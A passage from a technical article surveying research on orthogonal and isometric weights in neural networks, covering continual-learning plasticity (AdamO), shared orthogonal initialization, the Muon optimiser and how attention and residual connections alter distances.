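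The same caution applies to the removal tests of Dewage and colleagues. When they set everything above their cut-off to zero in Mistral-7B, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 81% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. This is unsurprising, since they had removed most of the size of the matrices. More surprisingly, removing about 219 values per layer from the supposedly random part of LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 25%, again the level of guessing. So the bulk carries information that the model needs, whether or not training shaped it.

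### Pushing singular values towards 1

Networks that learn many tasks in succession often lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) found that forcing the weight matrices of such networks to stay near isometry makes a large difference. This would have little effect if width alone already kept them there.

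Rosseau and colleagues argue for isometry using the tangent kernel. In a deep linear network with square orthogonal weights, the kernel is proportional to the matrix of inner products between the inputs. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, gradient descent can change the outputs about equally fast in every direction, which is what we want when the next task is unknown. When the singular values of the weights spread out, some changes to the output become very slow. No finite network can have an ideal kernel for every data set, so they treat isometry as a practical substitute.

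For a layer with at least as many outputs as inputs, they add the penalty

‖WᵀW − I‖_F² = Σ(s_i² − 1)²,

where the s_i are the singular values of W. For a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, they use WWᵀ instead. Their optimiser, AdamO, applies the penalty separately from the usual Adam step, so that Adam's rescaling of the gradients doesn't distort it. This adds a few percent to the training time.

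They tested the method on three series of image-classification tasks:

- 1,000 tasks that each shuffle the pixels of the images in a new way
- 200 tasks of memorising random labels for CIFAR-10 images
- 1,000 tasks that shuffle the labels of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes

AdamO outperformed the competing methods on all three, though only narrowly on the last, where most methods did well. The paper also tests agents on four small arcade games over 20 training cycles, with 15 million steps per game in each cycle. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, gradually lost its ability to learn, while AdamO kept performance steady. The paper presents these gains mostly as learning curves, so they are hard to summarize in a single number.

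NaP, one of the competing methods, normalises the features and keeps each matrix's Frobenius norm at its starting value, which fixes the average squared singular value but lets the individual ones spread out. L2 Init, another, pulls the weights back towards their starting values. Because all the networks started with orthogonal weights, L2 Init also favours isometry, but by limiting drift. AdamO lets a matrix move any distance as long as it remains close to orthogonal, and networks trained with it learned better. Keeping a matrix near isometry is therefore a different goal from keeping it near its starting point, which the theorems on lazy training rely on to preserve geometry.

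The fully connected networks in the image experiments had 512 units per hidden layer, and their measured singular values spread out under ordinary training. Much wider networks might drift less, but near isometry was useful in these networks because training didn't maintain it by itself.

The penalty also doesn't ensure that a layer preserves distances. A first layer that reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 512 must discard at least 2,560 directions, even if its rows are exactly orthogonal. For convolutional layers, Rosseau and colleagues flatten each kernel into a matrix before applying the penalty, but Qi and colleagues had pointed out that a convolution may not be an isometry even when its flattened kernel is orthogonal.

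### Isometry on a subspace, at the start of training

For a single task, it may be enough for the layers of a network to preserve length in only some directions. In *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025) required only that, at each input, the layers share at least a one-dimensional subspace on which every layer's Jacobian is an isometry.

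Their main example is a network of blocks Aᵀ ReLU(Bx + b), each 64 units wide. They drew one random orthogonal matrix Q, set A = B = Q in every block, and set the biases to zero. The first block then outputs Qᵀ ReLU(Qx). In the second block, Q cancels Qᵀ, and the ReLU has no effect because its inputs are already nonnegative. At initialization, a stack of any depth therefore computes the same function as a single block, and only the first ReLU discards information.

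The table gives the test accuracy on MNIST, in percent, for this method and two alternatives. One alternative uses independent normal weights, scaled for ReLUs, and the other draws new orthogonal matrices for every block.

| Blocks | Independent normal weights | Independent orthogonal weights | Shared orthogonal matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 97.1 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 91.5 | 97.2 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 97.2 |
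| 200 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 97.2 |

The networks in the last two columns all start with exactly isometric weights, but those with independent matrices fail at 100 blocks. Each ReLU removes about half of the directions, and when the matrices are independent, successive ReLUs remove different halves until almost nothing is left.

Massucco and colleagues imposed the condition only on the starting weights, then trained all the weights freely. In another experiment, they used 100 blocks that initially preserved a one-dimensional subspace and sent everything else to zero. This placed every image on a single line, destroying almost all of the data's geometry, but the networks still trained reliably. Training very deep networks therefore required a path for the gradients but didn't require preserving the data's geometry.

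Rosseau and colleagues needed to keep enforcing isometry because they trained each network on hundreds of tasks in sequence, starting each task with the weights learned on the previous one. Enforcing isometry during training can also help a little on a single task. In 2020, Qi and colleagues trained a 34-layer network without normalisation or skip connections on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. It reached 70.5% accuracy when they kept its convolutions near isometry throughout training, and 68.6% when they imposed isometry only at the start. Both figures are for a ReLU shifted to cut off values below about −1 instead of 0, which makes it closer to the identity. With an ordinary ReLU, the network with near-isometric convolutions reached only 46.8%, compared with 63.1% for a network with ordinary weights.

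### Orthogonal updates and orthogonal weights

Muon, a recent optimiser, also uses orthogonal matrices, but it constrains the training steps rather than the weights. It takes the running average of recent gradients, called the momentum, and replaces all its singular values with values close to 1 before updating the weights. The weights can still become far from orthogonal. For example, if a 2 by 2 weight matrix starts as the identity and each step adds 0.01 times the orthogonal matrix with 1 and −1 on its diagonal, its singular values after 50 steps are 1.5 and 0.5.

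Muon changes how the drift is distributed. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, each momentum matrix had one dominant singular value, often ten or more times as large as the others, which were concentrated near zero. An ordinary gradient step would act mainly on the dominant direction. Muon's step acts about equally on all directions, so its Frobenius norm is much larger for the same spectral norm. A single Muon step can't change any one direction much without changing the weights as a whole, but many steps can still add up along the directions the data occupy.

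Muon and the strictly orthogonal networks that Rosseau and colleagues tested both use Newton-Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, it repeatedly replaces a matrix X by (3X − XXᵀX)/2. This leaves the singular directions unchanged and turns each singular value s into (3s − s³)/2, which converges to 1 over repeated rounds if s starts between 0 and √3. Very small values grow by a factor of only 1.5 per round, so a value of 0.001 needs about 17 rounds to get close to 1. Because singular values in large models concentrate near zero, Muon may fail to orthogonalise some of its updates.

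Rosseau and colleagues applied seven rounds to the weights themselves each time the network processed data, which kept the linear layers almost exactly orthogonal throughout training. They regard this as the limiting case of AdamO. It also preserved plasticity in their supervised tests, but they still recommend AdamO with ordinary ReLUs for practical use because it takes little computation and constrains the network less.

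### What happens between the weight matrices

Exactly orthogonal weights preserve the geometry of features in a linear network, but most networks also have nonlinear components. Qi and colleagues cite the Mazur-Ulam theorem, by which any isometry from one normed space onto another is linear apart from a shift. A nonlinear layer that covers its whole output space must therefore change some distances.

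Some nonlinear layers preserve the length of small steps from almost every input. Rosseau and colleagues used one called MaxMin, which pairs the units and puts the larger value of each pair first. At almost every input it either leaves a pair alone or swaps it, so all the singular values of its Jacobian are 1. But it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), which reduces the distance between them from 1.41 to zero. The layer folds the space along the line where the two values are equal. A network with orthogonal weights and MaxMin units therefore satisfies dynamical isometry almost everywhere but can still bring distant points together.

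Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can change lengths even when the layer's matrix A is orthogonal. The length of x + Ax can be anywhere from zero to twice that of x, depending on the angle between x and Ax. This is the same range of stretch factors as for a square Gaussian matrix. Massucco and colleagues avoided this problem with blocks of the form x − 2Bᵀ ReLU(Bx + b), whose Jacobian is orthogonal at almost every input when B is orthogonal. Being closer to an isometry didn't make these networks easier to train. With 200 such blocks, accuracy on MNIST was 83%, compared with 97% for the shared orthogonal matrix without residual connections.

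In transformers, attention changes the distances between tokens even if the value and output matrices are isometries. For example, if the attention weights for two tokens x and y are 0.6 on the token itself and 0.4 on the other, the mixed tokens are 0.6x + 0.4y and 0.4x + 0.6y, which differ by 0.2(x − y). Attention has reduced the distance between them to a fifth of its original value, and no later isometry can restore it.

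In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025) found that in networks with random weights, the matrix of attention weights has one singular value much larger than the rest. This gap worsens the known tendency of tokens to converge to a single representation over many layers, especially in longer sequences. Removing the outlier reduces the problem.
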